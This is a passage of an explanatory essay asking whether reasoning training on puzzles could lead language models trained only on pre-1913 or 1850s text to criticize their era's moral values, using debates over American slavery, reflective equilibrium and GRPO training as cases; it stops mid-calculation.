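# Whether reasoning training free of modern content can lead period language models to criticize the values of their era

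## The question and the models it concerns

A period model is a language model trained from scratch only on text written before a chosen cutoff date. Research groups and hobbyists have built several since 2025, also calling them "vintage" or "history" models. Historians and social scientists want to study the written culture of a past era by asking these models new questions. AI researchers want a model whose training data doesn't contain the answers to their tests.

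Suppose a researcher takes a model whose training text stops in 1913 and trains it further on arithmetic and logic puzzles. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and nobody rewards or corrects anything the model writes about politics or morals. The researcher then asks about a practice that most publications of the time accepted, such as the exclusion of women from parliamentary elections in Britain. Does the model criticize the practice more than it did before the additional training? If so, is that because it has become better at finding contradictions among the moral beliefs of its era?

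The question matters partly because of its implications for present-day AI. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that the usual methods for giving AI systems acceptable values rely on the preferences of people living now, and so carry over those people's moral blind spots. If practice in reasoning alone could expose a blind spot, a model would have a way to move beyond the values it learned from people. The past is convenient for testing this because today's readers know which accepted practices later came to seem indefensible.

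### Terms

A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. After each prediction, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the real continuation more likely. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This training produces a base model, which can continue a letter or an encyclopedia entry but has not been trained to hold a conversation or solve a task.

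Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Developers usually start with instruction examples, which pair a request with a good reply, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ready-made instruction examples are modern, so using them would expose a period model to modern content.

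In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each of the model's attempts at a problem solely by checking the answer. For example, the model might have to work out the price of twelve yards of cloth when seven yards cost ten shillings and sixpence. It tries the problem several times, the program checks each answer against "18 shillings", and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that were correct.

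A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its final answer. In the cloth problem, that means converting to 126 pence, dividing by seven and multiplying by twelve. The checker normally looks only at the last line, so training can change the working in any way that raises the score. A researcher can also lengthen the chain of thought without training, by asking for more of it. The question about the 1913 model therefore has two versions, one about training on puzzles and one about thinking for longer.

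An ordinary program can't check whether an essay condemns colonial rule, so for tasks like this researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The scores serve as a reward during training or as a measurement afterwards. The judge is nearly always a modern model, so its scores reflect modern opinions about what makes a good answer.

Another method, coherence training, rewards a model when its judgements agree with one another and uses no outside labels. Unlike training on puzzles, it bases the reward on the moral judgements themselves, though not on anyone's view of which are correct.

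### Why a modern model cannot stand in

Training a model from scratch is expensive. It would be much easier to tell a present-day model to answer as if it were 1913, or to fine-tune it (train it a little further) on old books. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested both methods.

They first gave GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, passages from books of 1905 to 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. They then dated the continuations with a model they had trained to estimate publication dates, and measured the distance between the distribution of these dates and the distribution for genuine passages. A distance of zero means the two are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples didn't help. The estimated dates of its continuations clustered in the twenty-first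 century. GPT-1914, a small period model trained only on books of 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

Fine-tuning appeared to work far better. A smaller version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on about two thousand passages, scored 0.002, slightly closer to real period text than the period model. But the dating model probably relied on coarse features of style, so the researchers turned to human experts. They picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently and fine-tuned the modern model on questions and answers drawn from them. They always tested it on questions it had not seen. The experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and had to pick the one from a period source. They chose the real passage 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30%.

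An earlier attempt, in which experts judged each answer on its own, went badly, with only moderate agreement among them. One of the hard questions they had to decide was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone who grades a period model's moral views will face the same problem.

These tests measure style and plausibility, not moral criticism, and rest on a modest number of judgements. The more serious objection to a modern stand-in hardly needs an experiment, because GPT-4o's training text includes the century of argument that followed 1913 and the conclusions it reached. Fine-tuning changes what the model tends to write, but nobody can show that it removes what the model learned. If such a model criticizes the exclusion of women from the vote, memory is always a simpler explanation than reasoning. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues,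 2026) makes the related point that instructing a model to adopt a period persona does not reliably keep later knowledge out.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has 866 questions whose answers come from texts of 1831 to 1930. When models were scored on how much probability they gave the authentic answer compared with false or anachronistic ones, talkie-1930, the largest period model, did best among models with downloadable weights. On fill-in-the-gap questions it picked the authentic text 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a model with the same architecture and training compute that learned from present-day web text. But when models had to write their own answers, the period models could not compete with commercial ones, and no model was fully persuasive. A large modern model may well be the better choice for producing passable Victorian prose,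 but that does not help with the present question, because a model can imitate 1913 perfectly and still know everything about 1964.

The "historical" models in *ProgressGym* fail for the same reason. Qiu and colleagues released eighteen of them, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They started with Meta's Llama 3, in its 8-billion- or 70-billion-parameter version, and trained each model further on text from its century. Even the thirteenth-century models were therefore trained on the modern web before any thirteenth-century text. That may be acceptable for the project's purpose of giving alignment algorithms changing human values to follow or predict. But predicting how values will change doesn't require criticizing current ones. A model could predict from nineteenth-century trends that more people will gain the vote, yet find nothing wrong with how few have it.

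### The period models that exist

The remaining models are those whose makers controlled the training text from the start. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM and compares it with four others. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) presented the newest, a model of Classical Chinese, in October 2026. Hobbyists have also built such models. For example, *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training a model with 340 million parameters and a 1900 cutoff for about $80.

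In the table, B stands for billion and a dash marks a missing figure. GPT-1900's token count comes from the name of its model repository.

| Model | Cutoff or span of text | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 (target), Classical Chinese | 0.98B | 1.24B |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (v2) | 1800–1875, London | 1.22B | – |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34B | – |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29B | 22B |
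| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24B | 54B |
| GPT-1914 | 1880–1914 | 0.77B | 26.5B |
| Ranke-4B (a family) | from 1913 to 1946 | 4B | 80B |
| talkie-1930 | end of 1930 | 13B | 260B |

The token column gives the size of each model's training text, and some models went through theirs more than once during training. TypewriterLM, for instance, went through its 54 billion tokens about two and a half times. GPT-1900 is also relevant because its developer has tried to train it to reason.

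Levine and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they were training a larger talkie, at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, and hoped to release it that summer. Their project page still described it as a plan in mid-September, and no release was known as of early October. They also estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

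The existing models are still weak, which affects what anyone could learn from them. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions where guessing scores about 25%. TimeCapsuleLLM, Mr. Chatterbox and GPT-1900 scored between 22% and 24%. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie-1930 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model much smaller than talkie, scored 51.6%.

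Some of the gap comes from language. When the same researchers rewrote part of another test, on everyday common sense, in older prose, TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, though the modern model stayed ahead. Levine and colleagues also found that talkie performed about as well as its modern twin on numeracy, which is encouraging for a project that starts from arithmetic. Still, a negative result would be hard to interpret, because a period model that went on defending its era after training on puzzles might do so because it can't follow a moral argument.

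The dates in the table also need some caution, as Liu's first attempt shows. The open collections of pre-modern Chinese carry no publication dates, so he assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When asked to continue a list of emperors' reign names that ended with the one current in 1840, the resulting model supplied the next one. Liu rebuilt the collection, but a search using markers that his cleaning rules didn't use found more later material, including at least four whole books that appear to date from after 1840. He describes the result as a model whose text he selected and cleaned for an 1840 cutoff, with known exceptions. Every date in the table probably needs a similar qualification.

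### What would count as a critique from consistency

A model's period values are the moral beliefs that dominate its training text. A model makes a consistency-based critique when it rejects one of these beliefs on the ground that the belief conflicts with others the model holds. Here, "holds" means only that the model reliably affirms a belief across different wordings of the question.

Take three statements that a 1913 model might affirm when asked about each separately:

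- Whoever pays taxes to a state should have a vote in choosing its government.
- Many women pay taxes.
- It is right that women have no vote.

The three statements cannot all be true. The model produces a consistency-based critique if it affirmed all three beforehand, now rejects the last, keeps the other two, and gives them as its reason. It does not produce one if it merely switches to calling the exclusion unjust, or if it condemns the exclusion by appeal to a principle it never affirmed before. The contradiction alone doesn't determine which statement to reject.

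Two contradictory outputs from the same model may imitate two different authors, each of them consistent, because a period corpus contains the work of thousands of authors who disagreed with one another. For example, one question in *Chronologic* asks how central Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Macaulay was a British politician whose minute of 1835 promoted English education there. Underwood and colleagues took their reference answer from a 1922 book by the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu, who gave the credit to Indians themselves, but a government commission of 1882 had given it to Macaulay. A model that has learned from both can produce either answer, depending on how the question frames the speaker. A contradiction is therefore evidence against the model's outlook only if the speaker stays the same throughout.

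### Four places a critical answer can come from

Suppose the puzzle-trained model writes that it is unjust to tax women while denying them the vote. This sentence has four possible origins, and we can't tell which one is right from the sentence alone.

The model may be repeating period dissent, meaning criticism of the era's dominant beliefs that was already in print before the cutoff. Suffragists made this argument about taxation, and John Stuart Mill published *The Subjection of Women* in 1869. Any broad collection of English text up to 1913 contains a good deal of such writing. Training on puzzles could lead the model to repeat it without any moral inference, for example by making the model favour argumentative prose, where dissent is more common. Women's suffrage is therefore a poor test case, though it illustrates the question well.

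The model may have drawn an inference from period premises, combining the principle about taxes with the fact about women to reach a conclusion that it did not simply copy. Of the four origins, only this one would support a yes to the original question. This explanation would be most convincing for a practice that hardly anyone had criticized in print by the cutoff, because the model would have had little to copy.

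Leakage is any path by which information or values from after the cutoff reach the model. TypewriterLM, with its 1913 cutoff, produced an answer that reflected the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced it to a periodical catalogued under the year the series began, which let much later volumes pass the filter. Leaked attitudes are harder to detect than leaked facts because they have no date to check, and the same researchers warn that social values from after 1913 may have entered their model undetected. Leakage can also occur during post-training, through modern model judges and modern instruction examples.

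The last possibility is that the model is complying with a leading prompt. Post-training teaches a model to be a cooperative conversation partner, and a question such as "Isn't it unjust that women pay taxes and cannot vote?" already contains the criticism, so a cooperative answer repeats it. If the model would agree just as readily with the opposite question, its answer is not criticism.

These origins can also mix within a single answer. A model might agree because of the prompt and then borrow its reasons from Mill.

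No one appears to have run the whole experiment, which would train a period model on puzzles, ask it moral questions and rule out the other three explanations. Searches up to October 2026 found only work that covers part of it. Yakura and colleagues had talkie-1930 rate morally contested situations as good, bad or neither, which at least avoids suggesting the criticism in the question. But they gave the model no reasoning training, and they were studying the 240 participants, who each tried to predict the ratings of either talkie-1930 or a modern model, GPT-5.5. *MoralReason* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to moral reasoning, using 680 ambiguous scenarios, but it rewards decisions and arguments that fit a chosen ethical theory, so the moral content comes from the trainers. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) is closer to coherence training, since it concerns models that reward their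 own moral argumentation. According to its subtitle, the method makes them "decisive but pliable".

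## The philosophical argument: what consistency can and cannot demand

A period model can criticize its era's values as inconsistent only if the beliefs it learned conflict. There is good evidence that beliefs about American slavery did, because abolitionists pointed out the conflict in print and slavery's defenders replied. The replies matter as much as the criticism, since they show how people can remove a contradiction and keep the practice.

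### Two arguments from the 1850s

Abraham Lincoln left a handwritten page that his editors titled *Notes Regarding Slavery* and tentatively dated to July 1854. In it, he imagines that A has proved his right to enslave B, and asks why B can't use the same proof to enslave A. If A's ground is colour, so that the lighter man may enslave the darker, A must be a slave to the first man he meets with fairer skin than his own. If the ground is superior intellect, A must be a slave to the first man he meets who is cleverer. If A appeals to his own interest, anybody who would profit from enslaving A has the same right.

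If A justifies slavery by colour or intellect, his rule lets anyone who ranks higher enslave anyone who ranks lower, and almost everyone ranks below somebody. If he justifies it by interest, his rule lets anyone enslave another person when doing so serves the enslaver's interest. Either way, A's own rule permits someone else to enslave him. A doesn't accept that, so he has to give up the rule. This critique is based on consistency because Lincoln relies on no moral principle that A hasn't already accepted.

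The argument has two gaps. When A appeals to a trait such as colour, the argument works only if his rule ranks people by degree. Lincoln turned "white" and "black" into lighter and darker, but a defender of slavery could answer that he meant two fixed groups, with every member of one above every member of the other. The argument also requires A to object to his own enslavement. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare used "fanatic" for someone who would accept his own principle even when it counts against him. He conceded that arguments of this kind can't move such a person, but he thought fanatics were rare.

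Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, took a different approach in *What to the Slave Is the 4th of July?*, his speech in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852. He told his mostly white audience that they already held every premise he needed. Slaveholders had conceded that enslaved people were men by passing laws that treated them as morally responsible. By his count, Virginia punished 72 crimes with death if a Black man committed them, but only two if a white man did. Southern states also punished anyone who taught a slave to read, and nobody passes such laws about farm animals. Americans had also already declared that a man is entitled to liberty and is the rightful owner of his own body.

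Douglass also compared the foreign and domestic slave trades. The United States treated the foreign trade as piracy and paid for a naval squadron off Africa to stop it. Meanwhile, dealers inside the country bought and sold people openly, and their neighbours considered the business honourable. These two judgements about nearly the same act are inconsistent, and one can notice this without a general theory of rights.

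Much of Douglass's evidence comes from what slaveholders did rather than what they professed. A period model can't observe conduct, but statute books are text too, and a model trained on both Virginia's laws and its speeches about liberty would have the materials for his argument. But Douglass's speech and Lincoln's notes are themselves period dissent, which a model with a 1913 cutoff could simply repeat. The speech circulated in Douglass's lifetime, and an edition of Lincoln's works printed the notes in 1905.

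### Reflective equilibrium and the expanding circle

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "reflective equilibrium", a term John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person begins with judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and then revises judgements or principles until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

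Somebody who believes both that all men are equal and that slavery is acceptable can resolve the conflict by revising either belief. Another reference article, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, says that the inquirer isn't bound to favour one type of belief, and should revise whichever seems less likely to be true after thorough reflection.

Rawls restricted the starting point to considered judgements, which exclude those people make when frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. A planter's opinion that slavery is permissible would fail this test. A period model has no financial stake in slavery, but it learned from planters' writings along with everyone else's, and nothing in its training marked which opinions came from people who had one. So it may start from judgements that Rawls would have excluded.

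The method also has narrow and wide versions. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the narrow version to writing a grammar, which sets out the rules that a speaker already follows. Applying the narrow version to a period model would produce a tidy statement of its era's morality. Exceptions might disappear, but a prejudice that runs through all the judgements could easily survive as a principle.

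Wide reflective equilibrium brings in rival moral views and the arguments for them. Norman Daniels also gave an important role to background theories, such as those about what people are like and how societies work. Critics had complained that reflective equilibrium merely preserves what people already think, and Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved to the wide version partly to answer them. For a period model, that answer depends on which theories are available to it. It can use those in its training text and any that it can work out, but not the anthropology of the 1950s.

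Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) gives reason a larger role. Singer argues that human morality began with evolved concern for kin and for people who return favours. When members of a group have to justify their conduct to one another, "it benefits me" persuades nobody, so they look for reasons that others can accept. From this more impartial standpoint, each person's interests count as one set among many. Once people reason this way within their group, they can ask why the same standard should not apply to outsiders. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps on may end up further along than they intended.

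This would be a promising mechanism for a model with better reasoning skills, but it needs more than consistency. A person can apply the rule "everyone should put their own nation first" to all nations, including those that put his own last, without contradicting himself. To change his mind, Singer must also claim that membership of a nation isn't a good enough reason to treat people so differently. That claim may well be right, but it is a moral judgement, and a model must give it some weight before reasoning can extend it.

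### Four beliefs that cannot all be true

Suppose a model trained on American text of the 1850s affirms each of these when asked separately:

1. All men own the fruits of their labour.
2. The enslaved are men.
3. Slavery takes the fruits of their labour from them.
4. Slavery is permissible.

"Own" here means that nobody may take the thing without the owner's agreement. The first two beliefs imply that enslaved people own what their labour produces. By the third, slavery takes it from them without their agreement. Slavery therefore does what nobody may do, which contradicts the fourth belief.

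Any three of the four beliefs are consistent with one another, so dropping any one removes the contradiction. But only someone who drops the belief that slavery is permissible has criticized slavery. Americans of the period tried each of the other three options.

#### Denying that all men own the fruits of their labour

George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, rejected the principle itself. In *Sociology for the South* (1854) he denied that men are born with equal rights and wrote that it would be nearer the truth to say that some are born with saddles on their backs. The book startled even Southern readers, who had grown up with the Declaration of Independence.

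Fitzhugh went further in *Cannibals All!* (1857). He argued that humans belong to society by nature, as bees do, so there is no natural liberty to violate. He claimed to agree with Thomas Jefferson that all men have inalienable rights. But he thought that about nineteen people in twenty need someone to take care of them, and concluded that they have an inalienable right "to be slaves".

Fitzhugh didn't limit his defence of slavery to Black people, which makes him an awkward opponent for Lincoln. If told that his rule would put most white men under masters, Fitzhugh would agree. He removed an inconsistency by defending the enslavement of more people. Lincoln saw the danger of resolving the inconsistency this way. In an undated fragment that his editors place in 1858, he accused his opponents of trying to replace the standard "all men are created equal" with the right of one class to enslave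 another.

#### Denying that the enslaved are men

John Van Evrie, a physician and publisher in New York, accepted the abolitionists' logic but denied their premise in *Negroes and Negro "Slavery"* (1861). He writes in the preface that if a Black man were a man like himself in everything but colour, and the founders had meant to include him, then freeing the slaves would be a great act of justice. He reduces the dispute to whether that condition is true, and spends most of the book arguing that it isn't, with chapters on hair, the senses and the brain. The supposed science was false, but nothing is wrong with the inference from his premises, so practice in checking inferences would not expose the error.

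Chief Justice Roger Taney reached a similar conclusion by interpreting the words of the Declaration of Independence. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans, he admitted that "all men" would seem to cover the whole human family. But many of the men who adopted the Declaration owned slaves, and their conduct would have been flagrantly inconsistent with their principles if the phrase had included the enslaved. Taney considered them too honourable for that, so he concluded that the phrase excluded the enslaved.

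Douglass and Taney start from the same apparent contradiction, but Douglass concludes that the practice is wrong, while Taney concludes that the principle is narrower than it looks. Taney's history was poor. He claimed that nobody in the founding period had doubted the inferiority of Black people, but Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in his dissent that free Black men could vote in five of the original states. Still, a language model can easily narrow a principle this way. If it always reads "men" as "white men" in statements about rights, it has no contradiction to resolve and may never report that it changed the meaning.

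#### Denying that slavery takes the fruits of labour

Paternalists claimed that slavery was an exchange in which the slave worked and the master supplied food, clothing, housing and care in old age. Documenting the American South, a digital archive at the University of North Carolina, associates George Fitzhugh's *Cannibals All!* with this position. Fitzhugh claimed that enslaved men worked no more than nine hours a day in good weather, and that children and the old did no work and still had all they needed.

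His own definitions undercut the simple version of the defence. He defines the profits of slave labour as the part of the product that the master's power lets him appropriate, so he admits that the master takes something. His real argument is that employers take more from free workers than masters take from slaves, and then leave the workers to look after themselves.

He then used the demand for consistency against his critics, arguing that economists who measured value by labour ought "to be consistent" and condemn rent, interest and dividends as well, because capital does no labour. This is a serious challenge. Anyone who opposes slavery only because it takes part of what a worker produces has to explain why ordinary profit is different, and a good explanation would probably appeal to consent, violence and the right to leave. Douglass's speech covers all three, with its whips, chains and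 auctions. The four-belief argument leaves them out, so it isn't the best case against slavery, though it is convenient for showing how contradictions work.

Lincoln answered the paternalists more briefly in *Fragment of a Speech on Slavery*, another undated page. He remarks that people have written volume upon volume to prove slavery a good thing, yet nobody asks to benefit from it by becoming a slave himself.

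### How the weight of each belief decides the outcome

A reasoner who notices the contradiction has to give up at least one of the conflicting beliefs, and a simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Each belief has a credence *p*, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the reasoner believes it. We can measure how hard a belief is to give up by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The numbers below are invented for illustration. A credence of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.

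| Belief | Credence | Cost of giving it up | Who gave it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men own the fruits of their labour | 0.95 | 2.94 | Fitzhugh |
| The enslaved are men | 0.90 | 2.20 | Van Evrie |
| Slavery takes those fruits | 0.80 | 1.39 | Paternalists |
| Slavery is permissible | 0.85 | 1.73 | Lincoln, Douglass |

These credences already violate the laws of probability. At least one of the four beliefs must be false, so the reasoner's doubts about them should add up to at least 1. Here they add up to only 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.50. The reasoner is too confident overall and must lower at least one credence, but the laws of probability don't determine which.

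The smallest revision that removes the contradiction, at 1.39, is to deny that slavery takes the fruits of labour. A reasoner with these credences that spots the contradiction and makes this revision becomes a paternalist, with more consistent beliefs and a better-developed defence of slavery than before.

Now suppose the reasoner finds evidence, such as slave prices, about how much masters took from slaves' labour. A buyer who will also have to pay for food and clothing would normally pay a high price for a worker only if he expected the work to be worth more than the upkeep, so the price gives a rough idea of how much he expected to keep. Suppose this evidence raises the credence that slavery takes the fruits of labour from 0.80 to 0.95. The odds rise from 4:1 to 19:1, which requires evidence 4.75 times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. The natural log of the odds is now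 2.94, compared with 1.73 for the belief that slavery is permissible. The logic is the same as before, but the smallest change that restores consistency is now to give up the belief that slavery is permissible.

Log-odds are a reasonable measure of how hard a belief is to give up because they reflect how likely it is to be the false one. If the four beliefs are independent apart from the contradiction, and exactly one is false, the chance that it is any particular belief is proportional to the odds against that belief. With the original credences, the belief about slavery taking the fruits of labour has a 42% chance of being the false one, and the belief that slavery is permissible has a 30% chance. After the new evidence, the chance that slavery is impermissible rises to 45%. Criticizing slavery is then the most probable way to resolve the contradiction, but still less probable than the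 other three combined. If the reasoner's credence that the enslaved are men also rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance that slavery is impermissible reaches 53%.

Real beliefs aren't independent. People who profited from slavery had reason to believe both Van Evrie and the paternalists, and evidence against one might lead them to rely more on the other. A language model also doesn't have a single credence for each statement, since its answers vary with the wording and the supposed speaker. The calculation still isolates what better reasoning can contribute. Better reasoning can reveal that the four beliefs conflict and help work out what a price or a statute implies. Coherence training, which rewards agreement among a model's judgements, would by itself give the same reward whichever of the four beliefs the model gave up.

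Training on arithmetic puzzles supplies no new facts about slavery, so if it changes the model's verdict on slavery, it must do so by helping the model make better use of what it has already read. A model that becomes better at commercial arithmetic might draw new conclusions from plantation accounts. This is perhaps the most direct route from puzzle training to moral criticism. But the same skill could help the model calculate, as Fitzhugh tried to, that Irish tenants received less than Jamaican slaves.

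Another way to shift the balance is to weaken the belief that slavery is permissible by explaining where it came from. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates it with a pill that makes people believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Learning that you were given the pill doesn't show that the belief is false, but it removes your reason for holding it. In the example above, if the reasoner's credence that slavery is permissible falls from 0.85 to 0.75, the penalty for giving up that belief is only 1.10. Giving it up then becomes the lowest-penalty way to resolve the inconsistency, even without new evidence about what masters took.

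People in the 1850s could make debunking arguments too. Lincoln writes in the same fragment that nobody mistakes a worker's right to the fruit of his labour "except in a plainly selfish way". But his opponents could argue similarly, and Fitzhugh accused Northern employers of praising free labour because it cost them less. A debunking argument can undermine many of the beliefs in a period corpus at once, so a reasoner needs some further ground for deciding which to keep.

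### Coherent people with terrible values

So far the reasoner has started with a contradiction. But philosopher Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose values seem bizarre or monstrous to us but are fully consistent with one another and with the facts. One is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer. If such people are possible, reasoning from their own values will never lead them to ours.

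Street's title refers to a case from Derek Parfit, which the forum post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes at length. A man cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit considered this irrational even though the man doesn't contradict himself. Street thinks that once we imagine in detail how such a person would live, the charge of irrationality is no longer convincing.

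Making the eccentric coherent takes some care. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, reports one difficulty that Street herself raises. If the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier self will book a painful operation for Tuesday and his Tuesday self will regret it. The two selves then work against each other, and he looks more like several people with conflicting values than one person with odd ones.

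A slaveholder's beliefs can be logically consistent. He could believe that birth fixes a person's station, and that this would have applied to him had he been born a slave. He could make no false claims about anatomy and admit that he takes what his slaves produce. If a period model's values were consistent in this way, better reasoning would make it defend them more articulately.

Actual defenders of slavery differed from Street's eccentrics in that they relied on factual claims. Van Evrie rested his case on claims about bodies and brains, Taney on claims about what people believed in 1776, and Fitzhugh on claims about working hours and happiness. Evidence can test all of these claims, and much of what they claimed was false. This seems the best reply to Street here, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what morality is. Her eccentrics show that coherence can't guarantee criticism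 of an era's values, but this leaves open whether the values of 1850 or 1913 were coherent enough to withstand it.

Moral realists reply more generally that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so a coherent person can still be wrong about morality. Michael Huemer defends this view in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). He argues that when a moral claim seems true on reflection, a person has some reason to believe it unless they find grounds for doubt, just as they have some reason to believe what they see. On this account, Caligula is mistaken, much like someone with a consistent but false conspiracy theory.

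Street also answers this. As Dale and Saad summarize her 2006 argument, natural selection heavily shaped what seems right to people, and there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped anyone reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our intuitions tracked such truths. She concludes that moral facts depend on our attitudes, and that creatures with a different evolutionary history would have had different ones. According to Dale and Saad, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) accept part of the argument but think it undermines selfish values and not universal benevolence. If they are right, Singer's escalator has some support that doesn't come from consistency. Dale and Saad call the standing of all such arguments extremely controversial.

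Street and Huemer agree that consistency alone wouldn't lead careful reasoners to the same conclusions, but they disagree about whether anything else would. Huemer thinks intuitions can. But a period model has only the written record of other people's intuitions, including the intuition that Black people were inferior. Huemer's realism would help the model only if the accurate intuitions in that record were strong enough to outweigh the others.

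### Whether better reasoning changes goals

A related dispute in AI safety concerns the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. If the thesis is true, making a system more intelligent doesn't guarantee that its goals will improve.

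*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* challenges this with Parfit's case. It argues that a fully rational man would see that the day of the week has no bearing on how bad a pain is, and would start to care about pain on Tuesdays. Similarly, a vastly more intelligent being might see through other arbitrary goals. Street's followers would object that this builds the conclusion into the word "rational". If being rational includes responding to what really matters, rational agents converge on it by definition, but a system that scores well on logic puzzles may not be rational in that sense.

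A narrower argument is compatible with the thesis. Some goals refer to things the agent has to investigate. Suppose people in the early nineteenth century had told a powerful AI to govern justly. If "just" names a property with its own nature, the system might discover that slavery lacks it, much as chemists discovered what water is made of. Its goal would stay the same while its understanding of the goal improved. People who accept this argument should expect more capable systems to agree more on ethical questions, even with little moral content in their training data.

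Whether this works depends on how moral words get their meaning, a question on which Taney and Lincoln disagreed. Taney held that "all men" covered only the people its writers had in mind, while Lincoln treated the phrase as a standard the country had yet to meet. On Taney's view, a system that studies the word "just" in texts from 1850 will learn how people used it, including whom they excluded, whereas on Lincoln's view it could find that most speakers applied it wrongly. Text alone may not settle which view is right, because people of the time used the word in both ways.

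The orthogonality thesis has limited bearing on period models because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and implies little about what a given kind of training will produce. A model trained on puzzles could still come to reject slavery if the thesis is true, and if it is false, convergence on particular values might appear only in systems far more capable than talkie-1930.

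### Did argument help to end slavery?

There is some historical evidence about how far people revise their values when someone shows them a contradiction. Douglass doubted that they would revise them much. He told his Rochester audience that the case against slavery was already plain, and that "scorching irony, not convincing argument, is needed". He wanted to expose the nation's hypocrisy, which is a kind of inconsistency, but he thought Americans already saw the conflict and were content to live with it.

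Slavery's defenders preferred an economic explanation for abolition. Taney wrote in his opinion for the Supreme Court that Northern states had given up slavery because it was unprofitable in their climate, and that opinions about race had not changed. He cited merchants in some of these states who went on shipping captives from Africa to places where slave labour was profitable. Fitzhugh similarly thought serfdom ended in Europe because free labour had become cheaper. Both men had an obvious motive to deny that anyone had been persuaded, but the economic pressure could still have been real.

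The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson studied British abolition in her lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014). She argues that powerful people's moral reasoning tends to reproduce their biases when nobody challenges them. On her account, much of the change came from collective pressure, including petitions, boycotts and resistance by enslaved people, which forced those in power to take other people's claims seriously. Emancipation then served as an experiment that let people compare predictions about free labour with what happened.

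Huemer gives reason a larger role in this history. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), he points to a long movement across many societies towards liberal values, including the abolition of slavery. He thinks the best explanation is that people gradually correct their moral errors, with unusually reflective individuals leading the way. The trend is real over the last few centuries, but it doesn't isolate the effect of argument, because trade, wars, literacy and the pressure Anderson describes were changing at the same time, and societies copied one another.

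The two accounts suggest different obstacles for a period model. Slaveholders stood to lose their fortunes if they accepted Lincoln's argument, and a model has no such stake, so the failure of argument to persuade most slaveholders is weak evidence that it would fail with a model. But if Anderson is right, many people changed their minds only after hearing from those they had been able to ignore and seeing the results of emancipation. A model whose text stops in 1850 has only the testimony published by then and the early results from the British West Indies, and training on puzzles will not add to that evidence.

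## Controlled experiments: what reinforcement learning on mathematics draws out of a base model

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning on mathematics gives modern models new abilities or makes them use their existing ones more reliably. The question matters more for a period model, which starts with less ability and has never read a modern worked solution.

### One training step

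The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight, and each earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. GRPO then calculates each answer's "advantage", or how well it did compared with the rest of its group, from the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards (*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation.

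Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantages are then:

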